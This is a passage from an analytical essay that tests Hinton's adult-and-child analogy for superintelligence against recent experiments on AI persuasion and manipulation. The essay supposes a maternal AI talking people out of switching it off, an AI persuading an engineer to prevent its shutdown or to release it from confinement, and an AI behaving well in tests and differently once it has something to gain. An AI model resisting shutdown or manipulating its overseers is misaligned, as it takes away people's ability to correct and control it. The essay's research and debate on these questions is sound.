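Hinton could answer part of this criticism by saying "parental" instead of "maternal", since nothing in the proposal requires the AI to be female. But Boran also says that maternal instinct is a shaky, culturally loaded idea that doesn't fit the varied reality of caring for children. That is a more serious problem, because Hinton uses mothers as evidence that reliable care is possible. Egan reports that Hinton mentioned social pressure on mothers as well as instinct. If mothers' care depends a good deal on what other people expect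 of them, an AI with only the instinct might be less dependable than Hinton hopes, particularly if it had no reason to care what people thought.

Boran cites a related objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. A simulation that always led to caring behaviour would be good enough for the baby. But it is hard to know that it always would, since an AI might behave kindly in every test and then act differently once it had something to gain.

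### One adult, two motives

Hinton compares superintelligence to an adult with a child both to frighten people and to reassure them. The two comparisons are consistent because the adults want different things. The kindergarten teacher who bribes three-year-olds with candy wants power, and the mother wants her baby to do well. Both could outwit the child. Together, the comparisons imply that when the gap in intelligence is wide enough, what happens to the weaker party depends on what the stronger one wants.

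This weakens the warning. The mother is as far ahead of her child as the teacher is of the kindergartners, but she doesn't use her lead against the child. Anyone who accepts the remedy therefore has to accept that the teacher's success in taking power depends in large part on a motive the story takes for granted, even though the story seems to show that intelligence alone is enough.

The remedy of giving AI maternal instincts also leaves more room for manipulation than it seems to. Loving parents bribe and steer their children every day. In Hinton's 2023 version, the adult who offered a choice between peas and cauliflower was a parent who presumably wanted the child to eat well. A maternal AI might similarly talk people out of switching it off if it thought they would be worse off without it. It might be right, but they would have no way to overrule it if it was wrong.

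Human parents usually hand over control as their children grow up, and a good parent looks forward to it, but Hinton's proposal has no such stage. According to BetaKit, one of his slides in Toronto said that a maternal AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

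## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Hinton said on StarTalk that AI was "almost as good as a person" at persuasion and would soon be better. This is one of the few parts of his argument that researchers can already test. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

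Both could be right. Hinton meant persuasion in general, and an AI might be better than anyone at changing people's minds about rail fares but no better than a good con man at getting them to hand over their savings. The candy story depends on the harder kind of persuasion, though, because the children give up something worth far more than candy.

### Why there might be a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where fast calculation wins, but they think few real tasks are like that. They say the outcomes of many tasks, including forecasting elections and persuasion, depend partly on chance that no skill can remove, which they call "irreducible error", and that trained people already perform close to the limit. For persuasion, the reasoning is presumably that someone's answer to a bad offer depends mostly on what they want and whom they trust.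 If a skilled salesman already makes nearly every sale that anyone could make, a much cleverer one would sell little more.

The three-year-olds in Hinton's comparison are an awkward case for this view. A five-year-old who had persuaded half the class might blame bad luck for failing with the rest, and an adult might then persuade most of them. The best persuaders of one kind can't easily tell how much more persuasive another kind could be.

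Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against easy tests. In some experiments, people only have to say whether they believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice. In others, they are asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Neither kind of test provides much evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

### Changing opinions

Most experiments measure opinions. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for it, and then rate it again. If they end up at 60 on average, and similar people who had no such chat end up at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. That average could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't change. When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone signs a petition, a 10-point effect means that ten more people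 in every hundred signed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%.

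Other techniques had less effect. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Two methods from persuasion research, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the plain instruction. The models did best when they argued from plenty of relevant information, whereas Hinton expected AI to be good at manipulation because it had read Machiavelli.

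Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but the share for one version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to use facts. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, making many claims persuades people, and a model that makes more claims gets a larger share of them wrong.

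Telling a model to persuade with facts may not always work best. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall advantage for this kind of instruction, though it helped one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

### Against paid and trained people

Until recently, direct comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Many of the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard.

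Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with human persuaders who were paid for success. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, while a chat partner, either Claude or another participant, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with people 59.9% of the time.

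Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when the goal was to mislead. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. This fell to 62% when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did, so believing Claude cost them money.

Claude's lead also shrank by about a point with each question. At least once, some quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Adults can evidently become wary of an AI that has tried to mislead them, at least when they know enough to notice. The three-year-olds in the sticker experiment mostly failed to learn this wariness in eight rounds.

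The human persuaders in that study were ordinary recruits. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought more skilled persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered a £1,000 first prize. They also held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public and hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The listeners didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

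The AI models were more persuasive in every comparison. They moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 8.2 more than randomly chosen members of the public. By these figures, AI's lead over the elite debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over the public. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Most of those conversations took place in late 2025, so Hinton was probably already too cautious when he said "almost" in February 2026, at least about text arguments.

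The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This helped a little at most. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

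This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. At equal speed, the AI was no better than a very good human debater, as one would expect if the debaters were already near the limit of what skill can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor also said that people's lack of speed doesn't matter in most areas. Here it seems to have mattered a great deal, and nobody using an AI to persuade people would slow it down.

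The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters a lot in an election campaign but much less for Hinton's argument, because an AI trying to persuade someone to release it from confinement needs that person to stay convinced only until it is out.

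### When agreeing costs something

In the last of these experiments, people chatted with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

This finding counts against the idea of a ceiling on persuasion, because nothing could have tripled the effect of professional fundraisers if they were already close to the best possible result. But this is the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, since the sum was tiny and went to a good cause.

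People may be harder to persuade when more money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Talking the decision over with either ChatGPT-5.5 or a person made no difference to the amount. The conversations offered advice, though, and a fundraiser's pitch might have had more effect.

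Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

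The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Instructing the AI to use facts was the best method for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This fits Hinton's example of the Capitol, where a speaker got a sympathetic crowd to act. If the same holds for an off switch, an AI might be more likely to prevent a shutdown if the engineer already had doubts about it.

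Two other studies test something closer to manipulation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

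Warnings and labels lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Few people seem to have felt cheated. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered a dollar instead, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The chatbot had steered people between options they were mostly happy with, which is closer to the parent offering peas or cauliflower than to the adult offering candy.

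Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two versions of the model argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements, while a comparison group read cards with a similar slant. Both versions made people more likely than the cards did to stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had chosen, but neither clearly affected whether people spent money on a supplement.

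One version of the AI had instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30% of its replies, against 9% for a version with the same aim but no such instructions. The manipulative version was no better at changing people's minds about policy, though it did better on some measures in the other two areas. Because Akbulut and colleagues compared the AI with cards rather than people, their results can't show whether it is better than a trained human manipulator.

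Akbulut and colleagues also point out that researchers can't ethically do real harm to their participants. This makes the prediction about self-interest difficult to test where it matters most, such as when people could lose their pensions. So far the best evidence against the prediction is the quiz, in which an AI was better than paid persuaders at getting people to choose answers that cost them money. But those persuaders were untrained, the losses were small, and the quiz takers thought they were choosing the answer that would earn them money.

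Narayanan and Kapoor were also thinking of teams of trained people using simple software, but the debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in text they had prepared. The prediction hasn't been disproved so far, but the reason for it, that trained people are already near the limit, looks weaker than it did in 2025.

### The protest over GPT-4o

Outside the laboratory, users have resisted a company's decision to turn off a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a personality they were fond of, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then permanently retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

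Narayanan called such changes of personality "a whole new switching cost", and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes the remark with approval. On this view, the protest was a stronger form of the annoyance people feel when a company redesigns software they use every day.

That may be right, but the episode is still relevant to whether people would switch off an AI. OpenAI had full technical control of GPT-4o but reversed its decision because customers wanted the model back. The AI didn't have to persuade anyone at the company. If many people love or rely on a system, they could oppose shutting it down, and whoever controls the off switch will have to answer to them.

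OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be agreeable company, and users' attachment was a predictable result, whether or not the model had any aim of its own. The protest is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o was trying to survive. The users had received something like the candy in Hinton's comparison, but there was no counterpart to the adult asking for their votes. The second time OpenAI decided to retire the model, it went through with it.

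### Whether more capable models persuade better

Hinton expects AI's persuasive ability to improve along with its other abilities. Experiments so far show only a weak link between the two. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest they tested would gain only about 3 points.

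How developers finish training a model matters at least as much as its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the later one was more persuasive than larger models. After some extra training in choosing persuasive replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o.

More recently, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research on older models had found no difference. Similarly capable models still varied, with Claude Sonnet 4 the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the bookshop experiment, by contrast, five leading models from different companies did about equally well.

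Models have become more persuasive as they have become more capable, but not at the same rate, and a company could make a model more persuasive without making it more intelligent. Persuasiveness could still rise faster later. The 1.6-point figure comes from models released by early 2025, and linear extrapolation from them is a poor way to predict the persuasiveness of a system that understands people better than any person does.

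### How far this is from a kindergarten

In Hinton's comparison, the adult wins over all the children. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. That is a remarkable result for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but the AI still failed to persuade slightly more than half of them.

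The participants also gave up little. Most of them moved a slider on a screen, and those whose change of mind cost them money lost a pound or less. None of them handed over authority they couldn't take back. They also had no duty to refuse and no training or colleagues to help them refuse, whereas a person in charge of an off switch might have all three. In these respects, the experiments probably make persuasion look easier than it would be for an AI facing shutdown.

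In other respects, the experiments make persuasion look harder. The AI talked with strangers for a few minutes and knew almost nothing about them, while an AI working in a company might deal with the same operator every day for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would add to the effect. People would also probably come to trust an AI that was nearly always right, because it would give them little reason to grow wary as the quiz takers did.

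The gap in ability is the hardest part of Hinton's comparison to reproduce in an experiment. An adult's advantage over a three-year-old comes from understanding what the child wants, what it will believe and what it has failed to consider, rather than from making more claims per minute. The child can't understand the adult in the same way. When Hackenburg and colleagues took away the AI's speed, they found no sign of this kind of advantage over good human debaters. No experiment has tested a system that is as far above adults as adults are above three-year-olds, because no such system exists.
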